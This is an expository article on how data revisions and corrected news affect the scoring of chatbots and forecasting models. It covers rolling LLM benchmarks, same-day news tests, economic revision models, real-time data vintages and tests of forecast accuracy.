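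Rolling benchmarks adapt the answer key to each model. Suppose outbreak reports give 40 cases in March, 65 in April and 90 in June, and a model's training data end on 30 April. The benchmark removes the June report, so 65 becomes the current answer and 40 an outdated one, and the model loses no points for missing a report from after its training. But models with different training dates get different questions and keys, which makes their scores harder to compare.

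A second language model then labels each response as current, outdated or incorrect. On questions about changing outbreak facts, GPT-5 mini did best of the 12 models, with 50.6% of its responses current, 30.8% outdated and 18.6% incorrect. It got 71.4% right on questions about outbreak facts that had not changed. When it could choose from a list of answers, its score on the changing facts rose to 72.9%.

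Nakshatri and colleagues had people check a sample of 100 questions and found about 92% of the reference answers correct. The rule that the newest document is right is a bigger problem for case counts. In the invented example, 65 and 90 might both be correct because the outbreak grew between April and June, or the June report might have revised the number for April. Nakshatri and colleagues would call 65 outdated either way, because their answer key records publication dates but not the period each count covers.

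Answers based on legal texts are easier to keep current because an amendment usually states when it takes effect. For *Time Present and Time Past*, Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026) built 3,050 questions from 644 customs documents published by the government of Bangladesh between 1969 and 2025. Many questions ask for the rule in force on a particular date, and an old rule remains the correct answer for its own period. When the reference for a written answer contains one date, a response with the wrong date scores zero. The right date earns half the mark, and a correct explanation earns the rest.

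The best of nine models averaged 68.5% across the tasks. Accuracy reached only 26.7% on the task where the prompt contained a rule from the wrong period and models had to recognise that it did not apply. Someone who pastes last year's rule into a chatbot may therefore get a confident answer based on it.

The wording of a question can also affect whether a model gives the current answer. Phan and Nguyen tested 67 models on Vietnam's administrative reform of 1 July 2025, which reduced the number of provinces from 63 to 34. At least 20 of the models had learned about the reform. But when asked which province an old address belonged to, with no date given, 14 of these 20 named the new province alone in at most 11% of their answers. Adding a date raised this rate to as much as 100%.

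The placement of the date mattered. In a smaller follow-up, Phan and Nguyen put the current date in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's question. Ten of 12 models still gave only the old province in at least 68% of their answers. When the question began with "as of" and the date, and the models could reason before answering, seven of eight never gave only the old province. An outdated answer to an undated question is therefore weak evidence that a model does not know the current answer, so a rolling benchmark should put the date in the question.

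### Six chatbots on same-day news

Suzgun and colleagues did this in the largest of these news tests, opening their questions with phrases such as "Today is February 10, 2026". From 9 to 22 February 2026, they collected the top 15 articles each day from six BBC services, in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Gemini 3 Flash wrote 25 five-option multiple-choice questions per service per day, 2,100 in total. Six chatbots from 2025 answered them on the same day with their own search tools switched on.

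In a separate test, Suzgun and colleagues gave four of the chatbots questions with a false premise. They used Gemini 3 Flash to change one detail of a real story, such as a person or a date. The chatbots could choose a sixth option, such as "none of the above". The table shows the share of correct answers in both tests and how often a chatbot pointed out or corrected the false detail.

| Chatbot | Correct, same-day news | Correct, false premise | False premise noticed |
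|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | not tested | not tested |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 19% | 36% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | not tested | not tested |

These scores are high for events reported only hours earlier, but the list of options helped. On 6 April, Suzgun and colleagues asked one day's questions both with and without options. Without them, accuracy fell from 86.9% to between 70.2% and 71.1%, depending on which of three language models graded the answers. Gemini 3 Pro lost about 11 points and GPT-4o mini about 22, but the chatbots' ranking did not change. Since people rarely give a chatbot five possible answers, the scores without options are closer to ordinary use.

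Most mistakes came from the search. In 38.8% of the errors, the chatbot found nothing relevant enough, and in another 32.7% it found a source on the same subject with different details. This happened especially often in Hindi, where average accuracy was 79%, compared with 89–91% in the other languages. For example, BBC Hindi reported that 7% of the world's merchant sailors are Indian, but GPT-5 found another source and answered 10%.

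The four chatbots scored between 88% and 96% on ordinary questions, but false-premise questions from the same four days were much harder. One was about the birth name of Jesse Jackson Jr., with the false premise that he had died at the age of 84. It was his father, the civil rights leader, who had died. GPT-5 accepted the premise and chose "Jesse Louis Jackson".

Claude 4.5 Sonnet detected the false detail in 78% of the questions but often failed to pick the right option. Grok 4 detected it less often but scored higher, because its searches frequently found the correct facts anyway. The test had only 100 questions per chatbot, all in English, so these percentages are less certain than those for same-day news.

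Corrections also create false premises. Someone who read the first reports from Tumbler Ridge might ask about "the 10 people who died", which was the official number for a day. The false-premise test used invented changes, so it does not show whether a chatbot would recognise that a once-official number has been corrected. Such numbers may be harder to catch, because a search can find genuine news reports that support them.

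### When the story is later corrected

The BBC questions measure whether a chatbot agrees with what the BBC reported that day, which is usually but not always what happened. One question asked how many people watched Bad Bunny's Super Bowl half-time show, and the BBC article said 125 million. Gemini 3 Pro chose 135 million, a number from several headlines, and was marked wrong. Its search had also found 124.9 million viewers for the whole game and 128.2 million for the show, the latter based on ratings from the audience research company Nielsen. The BBC's number may therefore describe the game, and the best available figure for the show was not among the options.

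A question on 16 February asked how many children were among the "nine total victims" of the Tumbler Ridge mass shooting. The answer key had six, and GPT-5 answered five. CFTK-TV's *What we know about the victims of the mass shooting* lists five students and a teacher among the dead at the school, so GPT-5 may have left out a child who died elsewhere. The nine also include the suspect, whom few people would call a victim. Police had corrected the death toll to nine on 11 February, and there is no sign that the correction affected this question.

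A question about the death toll on 11 February would have been much harder to mark. Hairsine (2026) reported in *Canada* that police lowered the total from 10 to nine and the number of deaths at the school from eight to seven. Anyone asking how many people had died could have found four official numbers that day. If the BBC article still said 10, a chatbot marked against the key would have been marked wrong for giving the corrected total and right for repeating the mistake.

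The test can still be fair as an as-of evaluation, since a chatbot that reported 10 deaths on the evening of 10 February matched the reporting at the time. But it measures how well the chatbot follows current reporting, and an evaluator has to check the answers again later to find out whether they were true.

Suzgun and colleagues do not describe a second check of this kind. They corrected four reference answers, all because of faults in the questions, such as two options with identical text. They also left some doubtful answers in place. In one case, a BBC article gave the length of the border between India and Bangladesh as 2,500 miles (about 4,023 km), while the usual figure is 4,096 km, and the two figures matched different answer options. They list "evolving source material" as one likely reason even the best chatbots missed 2–3% of the questions in their strongest languages, but they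 do not measure how many answers it affected.

Even a few corrected stories could matter at this level of accuracy. Gemini 3 Flash missed about 92 of the 2,100 questions. If later reporting overturned 1% of the key, or 21 answers, up to 23% of the answers marked wrong might have been correct. Gemini 3 Flash leads Grok 4 by about 13 questions. Suzgun and colleagues advise against reading much into a gap this small, because Gemini 3 Flash wrote the questions and may do better on its own wording.

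Someone could still do the missing check by comparing the answer key with later reports and then re-marking the chatbots' responses, which Suzgun and colleagues have published along with the questions. Asking the chatbots the same questions now would not work, because they would search a web that already contains the corrections.

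## How much are official figures revised, and can the revisions be predicted?

Statistical agencies publish each new version of their figures, so the size of their corrections is easier to measure than that of corrections to news stories. In July 2025, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that employers had added 147,000 jobs in June. A month later it cut the figure to 14,000, and a month after that to a loss of 13,000. These revisions were unusually large, but since 2003 the agency's third estimate of a month's job growth has differed from its first by an average of 51,000 jobs, up or down.

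Once a year, the agency also makes a benchmark revision, replacing its survey estimate for March with a nearly complete count from the tax records that employers file for unemployment insurance. The revision published in February 2026 lowered the estimate for March 2025 by 861,000 jobs, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Technical Notes for the CES National Benchmark*.

The revision is only 0.5% of all jobs, so an answer key with a 1% margin would accept the old total as well as the new one. It is much larger relative to monthly job growth. The Cleveland Fed's *BLS Benchmark Revisions* (2026) explains that the agency spreads the difference evenly over the twelve months up to March. That takes about 72,000 jobs off each month's growth before seasonal adjustment, roughly half of the 143,000 first reported for January 2025.

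The benchmark revision is also revised. For March 2024, the preliminary estimate was −818,000 jobs and the final one was −598,000, or −589,000 with seasonal adjustment (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2025). For March 2026, the preliminary estimate is −79,000, according to the Bureau's *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National) Summary* (2026). The agency already plans to replace its official job count for that month, but will not do so until February 2027.

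Early estimates of economic growth are just as uncertain. In *News or Noise?*, Mankiw and Shapiro (1986) studied gross national product (GNP), then the main measure of US output, from 1976 to 1982. The revisions to quarterly growth had a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points at an annual rate. If the estimate published 15 days after the quarter ended showed no growth, there was an 18% chance that the final figure would show growth above 2%.

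Revisions can be large even when growth is averaged over several years. *A real-time data set for macroeconomists* (Croushore and Stark, 2001) collects vintages of US economic data going back to November 1965. Business investment grew by 5.7% a year between the end of 1989 and the end of 1994 according to the 1995 vintage, but by 2.7% a year according to the 1999 vintage. Compounded over five years, these rates give total growth of 32% and 14%. Growth in total output was revised much less, from 2.3% to 1.9% a year.

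An official figure can still be revised more than 30 years after its first release. Croushore (2008), in *Frontiers of Real-Time Data Analysis*, traces the revisions to US consumer spending growth for the second quarter of 1973. The first release was 0.8%. Three years later the official figure was −0.5%, in 1982 it was −1.3%, and in December 2003 it was revised to −0.2%.

The official death toll of Hurricane Maria, which struck Puerto Rico in September 2017, changed far more than any of these. By the end of that year the government had counted 64 deaths, including only those that officials had individually linked to the storm. The government then commissioned researchers at George Washington University to compare all deaths from September 2017 to February 2018 with the number expected without the hurricane. They estimated 2,975 additional deaths (95% interval 2,658 to 3,290), and the government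 adopted that estimate as the official toll in August 2018. Most of the increase came from the new method, which includes deaths that nobody had individually linked to the storm.

### Why the figures change

Late reports cause many of the early revisions. In 2024, the Bureau of Labor Statistics had received an average of 60.4% of its survey responses by the first estimate, 89% by the second and 90.9% by the third (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Late responses do not necessarily change the estimate. It falls if the late businesses added fewer jobs than the punctual ones, and rises if they added more (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2013). Backfill in disease data works in a similar way.

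Seasonal adjustment is a less obvious cause of revisions. The first estimate for July 2025 showed a loss of 1,066,000 jobs before adjustment and a gain of 73,000 after it, because employment falls every July, when schools are closed. The agency estimates the usual seasonal pattern from past data and updates the estimate as new months come in. The adjusted figure can therefore change a lot when the count changes only a little. For November 2021, adjusted job growth went from 210,000 in the first estimate to 647,000 in the third. The unadjusted figure rose by only 122,000, so the other 315,000 of the increase came from the adjustment. Revisions from seasonal adjustment shift growth from one month to another, and Croushore notes that they cancel out over a year.

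Other revisions come from better sources that arrive later. A new business does not appear in the jobs survey straight away, and one that has closed usually just stops replying. The agency fills both gaps with a statistical model until the tax records are ready. In the period that Mankiw and Shapiro studied, the first full estimate of GNP used data from only two of the quarter's three months for most of investment, government spending and trade. Annual surveys and tax returns added more data each July, and some industrial censuses came only every five years.

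Finally, agencies change their definitions and methods. Such a change caused most of the drop in investment growth. Until 1996, US statisticians valued each year's output at the prices of one base year, most recently 1987. Computers had become much cheaper since then, so counting a computer sold in 1994 at its 1987 price exaggerated the growth of investment. The new method, chain weighting, keeps updating the prices. *Improving Biased Forecasts in Real Time* (Croushore, 2025) gives another example: the decision in 2013 to count intellectual property products as output, which raised GDP for most past periods.

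Some of these causes are easier to predict than others. Jacobs, Sarferaz and colleagues (2013) note in *Modeling Multivariate Data Revisions* that early and seasonal revisions recur regularly, so a model can in principle forecast them. Changes of method are much harder to handle. For example, nobody could have predicted Maria's later toll from how the count had grown to 64.

### News and noise

Whether a regular revision is predictable depends on how the agency produced its first release. Mankiw and Shapiro describe two extreme cases. If *p* is the first release and *f* is the final value, the revision is *f* − *p*.

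- **Noise:** *p* = *f* + *e*, where the error *e* is unrelated to the final value *f*.
- **News:** *f* = *p* + *v*, where the error *v* is unrelated to the first release *p*.

The two equations differ in what the error is unrelated to. We'd expect noise if an agency simply published the result of an incomplete survey. An unusually high result is then likely to be high partly by chance, so the revision will tend to lower it. We'd expect news if the agency had already used everything it knew to forecast the final value. Only new information can then change the figure, so nobody can predict the direction of the revision from the first release.

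In an example from Croushore, an agency's incomplete survey shows output growing by 1.2%. Employment has grown by 1.5% and output per worker has recently been growing by 1.0%, which together suggest 2.5%. A separate measure based on incomes shows 0.8%. The agency could publish the 1.2% and let later data remove the noise. If experience shows that the three indicators deserve equal weight, it could instead publish their average, 1.5%, and later revisions would be news.

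The invented figures below show both cases. Each case has four equally likely outcomes, the average growth rate is always 2%, and every revision is one percentage point up or down.

| Case | First release (*p*) | Final value (*f*) | Revision (*f* − *p*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 1% | 0% | −1 |
| News | 1% | 2% | +1 |
| News | 3% | 2% | −1 |
| News | 3% | 4% | +1 |
| Noise | 0% | 1% | +1 |
| Noise | 2% | 1% | −1 |
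| Noise | 2% | 3% | +1 |
| Noise | 4% | 3% | −1 |

In the news case, a first release of 3% is as likely to be revised up as down. In the noise case, a first release of 4% is always revised down to 3%, and one of 0% is always revised up to 1%.

Economists test for this with two regressions. To test the news model, they regress the revision on the first release:

*f* − *p* = *a* + *b* · *p* + error

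If revisions are news, *a* and *b* are both zero. In the noise rows of the table, *a* is 1 and *b* is −½, so the predicted revision is +1 after a first release of 0%, zero after 2% and −1 after 4%. To test the noise model, they regress the revision on the final value instead:

*f* − *p* = *c* + *d* · *f* + error

If revisions are noise with an average of zero, *c* and *d* are both zero. In the news rows, *c* is −1 and *d* is ½. This second regression is useful only for diagnosis, because a forecaster does not yet know the final value.

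The two models also imply opposite changes in variance, the average squared distance from the mean. In the news case, the first releases have a variance of 1 and the final values a variance of 2, because a good forecast varies less than what it forecasts. In the noise case, the first releases have a variance of 2 and the final values a variance of 1, because the first releases contain errors that later disappear. An evaluator can get a first hint of which model fits by checking whether a series becomes more or less variable as the agency revises it.

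### Which model fits real figures?

Mankiw and Shapiro concluded that revisions to GNP growth were close to news. They compared five successive estimates for each of 28 quarters, from one made before the quarter ended to the figures in force in February 1985. The standard deviation of real growth rose from 3.8 percentage points in the earliest estimates to 4.6 in the last, as the news model predicts. The revisions had no significant correlation with the earlier estimates, and interest rates and stock market returns did not help to predict them either. However, the small revision between the estimates made 45 and 75 days after the quarter tended to be upward.

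Revisions to US GNP look less like noise than the revisions to the US money supply examined in an earlier study. One possible reason is that the staff who compile GNP meet to adjust the estimates before publishing them, whereas the central bank may be reluctant to use its own judgment in estimating the money supply because it also tries to control it.

The sample was small, and later work was less favourable to the agencies. Aruoba (2008), in *Data Revisions are not Well-Behaved*, found that revisions to major US economic series did not average zero, so the first releases were biased. The revisions were also large compared with the figures, and information available on the day of the first release helped to predict them. On this evidence, first releases could often be better forecasts of the later values.

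A pattern found in old revisions may not have been usable at the time. An apparent bias, for example, may come from a change of definition that nobody could have foreseen. Croushore knew of only a few studies that had explicitly shown revisions to be predictable in real time. One was Aruoba's, and the others covered US retail sales, Mexican industrial production, and GDP in Japan and the United Kingdom. Agencies may also change their methods in response to this research. When revisions to US industrial production proved predictable, the Federal Reserve changed how it compiled the figures, and the pattern disappeared.

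Past revisions to the job figures can be a poor guide to later ones. In 2021, the third estimate was above the first in eleven of twelve months, and the average revision for the year was +159,000 jobs. A forecaster who added 159,000 to every first estimate in 2022 would have missed the third estimates by about 165,000 on average, compared with 28,000 without the correction. In 2025, all ten revisions for January to September and November were downward. The average revision since 2003 is only +8,000, so a fixed correction based on the whole period would barely change the estimates.

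Croushore found the same difficulty with professional forecasts of US corporate profits as a share of GDP. The forecasts were clearly biased in the past data, but the bias changed over time. Correcting for it improved the forecasts significantly only when he judged them against the most recent vintage of the data.

There is some evidence that the annual benchmark revisions to the job figures are partly predictable. In the Cleveland Fed analysis, Pinheiro and Quinlan tested whether earlier benchmark revisions were related to the newly revised figures in each year from 2010 to 2025. When the model included all the past months they considered, the relationship was statistically significant every year, though weaker recently. This suggests that the revisions are not pure news. But the test detects only a correlation, so it does not measure how much closer to the later figure a corrected estimate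 would have been. They also found no sign that the revisions have changed fundamentally, despite the large ones in 2024 and 2025.

### When no published value is the truth

The tests so far treat the final value as the truth. For Mankiw and Shapiro, "final" meant the figures in force in February 1985, which statisticians have since revised again. Jacobs and van Norden (2011), in *Modeling data revisions*, developed a model that does not need any published value to be true. Jacobs and colleagues later extended it to several related series. For each release, it says:

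published value = truth + news error + noise error

The noise error is unrelated to the truth, as before. The news error comes from information that the agency does not have yet. Each release contains more of this information than the previous one, but even the final release may lack some of it.

Suppose true growth is 3.0%. The first release lacks information that would add 0.8 points and has a sampling error of +0.3, so the agency publishes 3.0 − 0.8 + 0.3 = 2.5%. By the second release, information that adds 0.6 points has arrived and the sampling error has changed to −0.1, so the agency publishes 3.0 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 2.7%. The revision of +0.2 consists of 0.6 points of news and −0.4 points of noise, and the latest value is still 0.3 points too low.

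Nobody can observe the 3.0%, so the model estimates it from several releases of each figure over many periods. It relies on the fact that news, unlike noise, moves with the true value, and on an assumption about how the true series develops over time. In their study of Swiss trade and other international payments, Jacobs and colleagues assumed that each quarter's true value depends on those of the previous two quarters. They first adjusted the data for major changes of method, because the model is meant for regular revisions. The resulting estimate has a margin of error and is only as reliable as these assumptions.

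The same approach can combine different measures of one quantity. A country's total spending on its output should equal the total income earned from producing it, but official estimates of the two usually differ, and agencies revise both. *Can GDP measurement be further improved?* (2018) models the two estimates together, with news and noise in each, and does not assume either is correct.

### Answering differently from the first release

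A system that knows the first release can repeat it or give a different answer. Whether a different answer is sensible depends on the kind of revision to expect. In the invented table above, one simple strategy is to move every first release halfway towards the average of 2%, so that 4% becomes 3% and 1% becomes 1.5%. The average squared errors, measured against the final values, are:

| Kind of revision | Repeat the first release | Move halfway to the average |
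|---|---|---|
| News | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| Noise | 1.00 | 0.50 |

When revisions are noise, the system halves its average squared error by departing from the official figure. An evaluator who marked it against the first release would penalise it for the better answer. When revisions are news, the same strategy makes the answers worse, because the agency has already allowed for everything the first release can show.

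To beat the first release in the news case, a system needs information the agency did not use, such as private payroll records. If a system regularly beats first releases that are close to news, an evaluator should check for hindsight leakage before crediting it with skill.

One good answer proves little in either case. In the news rows, a system that always subtracted one point from the first release would be right half the time and two points off the other half. Its average squared error would be 2, twice that of a system that repeated the official figure. An evaluator needs answers for many reference periods, and should compare their errors with those from repeating the first release. The periods should cover several years, because a system that always added jobs to the first estimate would have looked excellent in 2021 and poor in 2025.

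If the first release is biased, a system can improve on it by adding or subtracting the usual revision, for as long as the bias lasts. A change of method has to be treated differently. A system that put Maria's toll at about 3,000 in December 2017 would have contradicted the official count of 64, but it could have been estimating all additional deaths, which the official count was not designed to measure, rather than predicting a revision. As with flu-like illness, the question has to include the definition being used.

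Evaluation is harder still if even the latest value contains errors. In the example with true growth of 3.0% and a latest value of 2.7%, a system that answered 3.0% would appear to be off by 0.3 percentage points, while one that answered 2.7% would get a perfect score. The Jacobs and van Norden model can estimate how large such errors usually are, but it cannot determine the true value for a particular quarter. Evaluators still have to choose a published value to score against, and the choice can change which system looks better.

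## Which version of a figure should a score use?

An evaluator separately chooses which version of the data a system may see before it answers and which version to mark the answer against. For example, the evaluator could show a system only the data that were public in May 1977 and mark its answers against values published in 2000.

As-of evaluation needs old vintages, which can be hard to get. FRED, the free economic database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, returns figures as they stand today unless the user asks for an earlier date.

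### Rebuilding the data of a past day

Researchers used to piece together old data separately for each study. In 1991 Dean Croushore and Tom Stark, at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, began a shared collection. Croushore (2005), in *Forecasting with Real-Time Macroeconomic Data*, recalls that people kept claiming their new forecasting models beat the bank's survey of professional forecasters. But they had tested their models on revised data that the forecasters never had.

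Croushore and Stark copied figures from old publications and built one vintage per quarter, each showing the data as they stood on the 15th of the quarter's middle month. Dating the figures was the hard part, because publications that listed revisions did not always give the day they became available. The collection took about eight years. To catch typing errors, Croushore and Stark checked whether the components of output added up to the total and plotted growth rates to look for implausible values.

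In the finished table, each column is a vintage and each row is a reference period. This extract shows US output after adjustment for inflation, in billions of dollars:

| Reference period | Nov 1965 | Feb 1966 | May 1966 | Nov 2003 | Feb 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 1965 | 609.1 | 613.0 | 613.0 | 3,050.7 | 3,214.1 |
| Q4 1965 | – | 621.7 | 624.4 | 3,123.6 | 3,291.8 |
| Q3 2003 | – | – | – | 9,797.2 | 10,493.1 |
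| Q4 2003 | – | – | – | – | 10,597.1 |

A column shows what a forecaster could see at the time, and a row shows how one figure changed. Both figures used to calculate a growth rate have to come from the same column. In the February 2004 vintage, output grew by 1.0% in the last quarter of 2003. Dividing that vintage's fourth-quarter figure by the November vintage's third-quarter figure would give 8.2%, because the agency changed the base year for prices in between.

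ALFRED, the archive of FRED, holds the same kind of information in another form. It opened in 2006 and stores each value with the first and last day on which it was current. For example, FRED reports that the US unemployment rate for January 1990 was 5.3% when it came out on 2 February 1990, and that the agency revised it to 5.4% on 8 March 1996. If there was no other change in between, the archive needs two records:

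| Reference period | Value | Current from | Current until |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1990 | 5.3% | 2 February 1990 | 7 March 1996 |
| January 1990 | 5.4% | 8 March 1996 | next revision, if any |

An evaluator can rebuild the vintage of any day from such records in four steps:

1. Download every record for the series, with an explicit start and end date in the request. According to FRED's *Real-Time Periods*, the full history runs from 4 July 1776 to 31 December 9999.
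2. For each reference period, keep the record whose dates include the day of the system's answer. Both end dates count, so the rate is 5.3% for an answer given on 7 March 1996 and 5.4% for one given a day later.
3. Remove the "until" dates before the system sees the data. In 1990 nobody knew that the 5.3% would last until 1996.
4. Calculate growth rates and other changes from the values that remain.

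A date does not show the hour of publication, so a question asked in the morning could be paired with a figure released that afternoon. Ahmed treats each vintage as the state of the archive at the end of the day, and suggests repeating the test with every figure held back by one business day. Ahmed's software also checks for leaks by changing every future revision in the data and confirming that the forecasts stay the same.

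Even in a correctly rebuilt vintage, the oldest figures have been revised many times and the newest not at all. Croushore cites a study by Koenig, Dolmas and Piger, who forecast current-quarter output growth better when they estimated their equation from first releases alone. Other studies disagree, so an evaluator should let the system choose which figures to use. The evaluator can also give it earlier vintages, since those were public too.

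### When a test uses revised data

The US index of leading indicators, which combines several series that are supposed to turn before the economy does, shows how misleading revised data can be. The December 1989 version of the index gives a clear warning of the recession that began in November 1973, but the version available in September 1974, ten months into that recession, was still rising. Croushore explains that the Commerce Department changed how it built the index after this failure, so the later version partly reflects knowledge of the recession it appears to predict.

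Earlier tests of the composite leading index fitted an equation to past data and measured its errors on those data or on a later part of them. *Forecasting Output with the Composite Leading Index* (Diebold and Rudebusch, 1991) instead used the figures available at the time of each forecast. According to McGuckin and Ozyildirim's summary, the index predicted industrial production on the revised data but not in real time.

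The index may be more useful than this suggests, since Heij, van Dijk and Groenen (2009) found that it could forecast industrial production growth in real time. But the older method of testing is still unreliable, because it would have scored the index well whether or not it could forecast in real time. Croushore lists other relationships that looked strong in revised data and mostly vanished in real time, including the money supply's ability to predict output.

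The leading index is an extreme case because it had been redesigned in hindsight. Stark and Croushore (2001), in *Forecasting with a Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists*, tested a much simpler model, which predicts next quarter's inflation from the previous four quarters. They ran it for each quarter from late 1965 to 1999, once with the vintage available at the time and once with the August 1999 vintage. Both runs used only data for quarters before the one being predicted, but the second used later versions of those figures. This form of hindsight leakage is easy to overlook.

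They also scored the forecasts in more than one way. The table shows the root-mean-squared error, the square root of the average squared error, in percentage points. A "comprehensive revision" is an overhaul, done about every five years, in which the agency may change its definitions.

| Data the model saw | Marked against August 1999 values | Marked against the last values before a comprehensive revision |
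|---|---|---|
| August 1999 vintage | 1.35 | 1.61 |
| Vintage of the time | 1.54 | 1.73 |

A researcher who used the latest data for both the model's inputs and the scoring would report an error of 1.35, while a forecaster using the same model in real time would have had an error of 1.73. Between a third and a half of the difference comes from the input data and the rest from the values used for scoring, so correcting only one would leave much of the difference.

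Stark and Croushore describe a fictional analyst, Frank Forecaster, who finds a published inflation model with an error of 1.90 for 1975–79. His own simple model has an error of 1.53, so he concludes that it is better. He later learns that the two models are identical, but the published one was run in real time.

For output growth, by contrast, the error was nearly the same with the latest data throughout (3.63) as in real time (3.61). In the first half of the 1970s, the model did worse with the 1999 data than with the data available at the time (4.86 against 4.39), even when Stark and Croushore scored it against the 1999 values.

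One reason for the contrast is that inflation is more persistent, so a forecast of it leans more heavily on recent figures. Suppose a forecast is

*a* + *b*₁ · (last quarter) + *b*₂ · (the quarter before)

If the agency revises the figures for the two quarters by *R*₁ and *R*₂, the forecast moves by *b*₁*R*₁ + *b*₂*R*₂. Raising both figures by one point raises the forecast by 0.9 points if the weights are 0.7 and 0.2, but by only 0.3 points if they are 0.2 and 0.1. In practice, revised data also change the estimated weights and sometimes the number of past quarters in the model. The forecast of output growth for the last quarter of 1975 ranged from 4.89% to 10.68% depending only on the vintage of the data.

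The advantage a system gains from being tested on revised data varies with the series and the period, and is sometimes negative. An evaluator therefore cannot correct the score by subtracting a fixed amount, and has to rerun the test with the right vintages.

### Three answers and three winners

Rebuilding the inputs does not settle which value belongs in the answer key. Suppose an agency first reports growth of 2.0%. The mature value is 2.6%, and the latest value is 3.1%. Before the first release, system A answered 2.1%, system B 2.7% and system C 3.0%. Their errors, in percentage points, are:

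| Value in the key | A (2.1%) | B (2.7%) | C (3.0%) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First release, 2.0% | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.0 | A |
| Mature value, 2.6% | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | B |
| Latest value, 3.1% | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | C |

Each system has the smallest error on one version of the figure. B has the lowest average error, 0.4, but only because its answer lies in the middle, and nobody needs to know the average of three versions of a figure. The systems may have answered different questions. A may have predicted the announcement while C estimated what really happened. If the question had asked for "the growth rate the agency will first publish", A would be the clear winner, and C might have given another answer.

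The order can change with real data too. When Stark and Croushore scored forecasts of output growth one quarter ahead against the 1999 values, their model had a slightly smaller error using the data available at the time (3.59) than using the 1999 data (3.62). When they scored against values published one to two years after the quarter, the 1999 data gave the smaller error (3.52, against 3.64 for the data available at the time). These gaps are small, and Stark and Croushore had not yet tested whether they could be due to chance.

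### Which version serves whom?

Waiting longer does not always bring a figure closer to its eventual value. The estimate of US output growth for the first quarter of 1977 was 5.2% in the first release, 7.5% three months later and 9.6% in early 1981. By 1986 it had fallen to 5.6%, and in May 2000 it was 5.0%. An answer of 5% would have been close to the first release, far too low in early 1981 and exactly right in May 2000. No delay guarantees an accurate figure, so the choice of version should depend on what people will use the answers for.

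The first release suits people who have to react to the announcement, such as traders. It is available soonest and never changes, so a benchmark can publish its scores quickly and keep them. But it preserves the agency's early mistakes. One index of uncertainty about economic policy jumped by 300% in its release of 6 January 2021, according to the FRED Blog's *What can ALFRED do for you?*, and its publishers corrected the error the next day. An answer key made of first releases would still contain the jump. The first report on US jobs in September 2017, a month of two hurricanes, showed a loss of 33,000. The next two estimates for that month showed gains of up to 38,000, so a system that correctly said employment had grown would have been marked wrong against the first release.

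A later numbered release, such as the third estimate of monthly job growth, is useful for following the current state of the economy. It comes two months after the first, when most of the late survey replies are in, and normally uses the same definitions. However, the time between releases varies by series. The second version of the uncertainty index came one day after the first. An answer key that uses the third release of every series would mix figures published days after the first release with others published months after.

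The mature value avoids this by fixing the delay instead of the number of releases. It gives every reference period the same time to settle, and it suits budget planners and others who need a dependable figure by a known date. The evaluator still has to choose a delay that fits the agency's calendar. For US jobs, Ahmed's default of 180 days is too short to include the count from tax records. The benchmark revision of February 2026 used that count to correct the months from April 2024 to March 2025, whose first estimates came out 10 to 21 months earlier. An evaluator who wants every month to reflect the tax records has to wait nearly two years.

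The last value before a change of definition is the fairest choice for comparing forecasting methods over many years, because forecasters cannot be expected to predict how statisticians will redefine output. Just before the switch to chain weighting, US forecasters were still predicting the old measure, since official figures for past years under the new one did not exist yet. But some periods get almost five years of revisions before the next change, while others get only a few months. If the change comes before the first release, no value exists under the old definition. Stark and Croushore could score 132 forecasts made four quarters ahead against the latest values, but only 112 against the last values before a change.

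Historians and others who want the best current account of the past need the latest value. Croushore considers it the natural choice for a forecaster trying to predict the true level of output, unless a new definition has changed what is being measured. If a benchmark uses the latest value as its answer key, the key depends on the day the data was downloaded and is less settled for recent periods than for old ones. For the newest period, the latest value is the first release. Recent figures can still change a lot. For example, the FRED Blog reports that a single round of revisions changed Alaska's growth for the first quarter of 2026 from 2.8% to −3.8%.

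If a benchmark has several kinds of users, the evaluator can ask for more than one version of a figure and score each answer separately. The question should name the version, since a system can't reliably give the right one if it isn't specified. The evaluator should also choose the version or versions before seeing any scores. Otherwise, as the example of the three invented systems shows, the evaluator could easily pick the version that makes a favourite win.

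### Testing whether a lead is due to chance

Once the key is fixed, an evaluator will want to know whether one system's lead could be luck. A standard method, which Diebold and Mariano published in 1995, starts from the difference between the two systems' squared errors in each period. Write *d̄* for the average difference over *P* periods, and *S* for the variance of the differences, including any correlation between neighbouring periods. The test statistic is

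*t* = *d̄* / √(*S*/*P*)

If the systems are equally accurate, *t* should fall outside ±1.96 only about 5% of the time.

Diebold and Mariano designed the test for forecasts that do not depend on estimated coefficients, but it usually works for fitted regression models too. Fitting by least squares makes a model's errors uncorrelated with its inputs in the training data. If new data behave like the training data, the forecast errors are also uncorrelated with the inputs, so small mistakes in the coefficients have little effect on the comparison.

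Clark and McCracken (2007) show in *Tests of Equal Predictive Ability with Real-Time Data* that predictable revisions can make a model's forecast errors correlate with its inputs. Most of the training data have already been revised, but each new forecast starts from a fresh figure that may contain noise, the kind of error that later data remove. Suppose the true relationship is *y* = 0.4*x*, and noise makes the first release of *x* one point too high. The forecast is then 0.4 points too high. High inputs therefore tend to go with forecasts that are too high, and this correlation lets mistakes in the estimated coefficients affect the comparison between models.

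The test then needs a different variance in place of *S*:

Ω = *S* + 2(1 − ln(1 + π)/π) · *C*

Here π is the number of test forecasts divided by the number of training observations at the start of the test, and *C* measures the effect of the coefficient errors. The multiplier in front of *C* is 0.18 when π is 0.2 and 0.61 when π is 1, so the correction matters less when the training period is much longer than the test. If revisions are pure news, *C* is zero. *C* can also be negative, so the ordinary test may find a winner too rarely as well as too often.

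In small samples, the adjusted test did better even when theory required no adjustment. In simulations with news alone, where the target rate of false positives was 5%, the ordinary test wrongly found a difference in 6% to 28% of cases, depending on the sample size and how far ahead the models forecast. The adjusted test did so in 4% to 12%.

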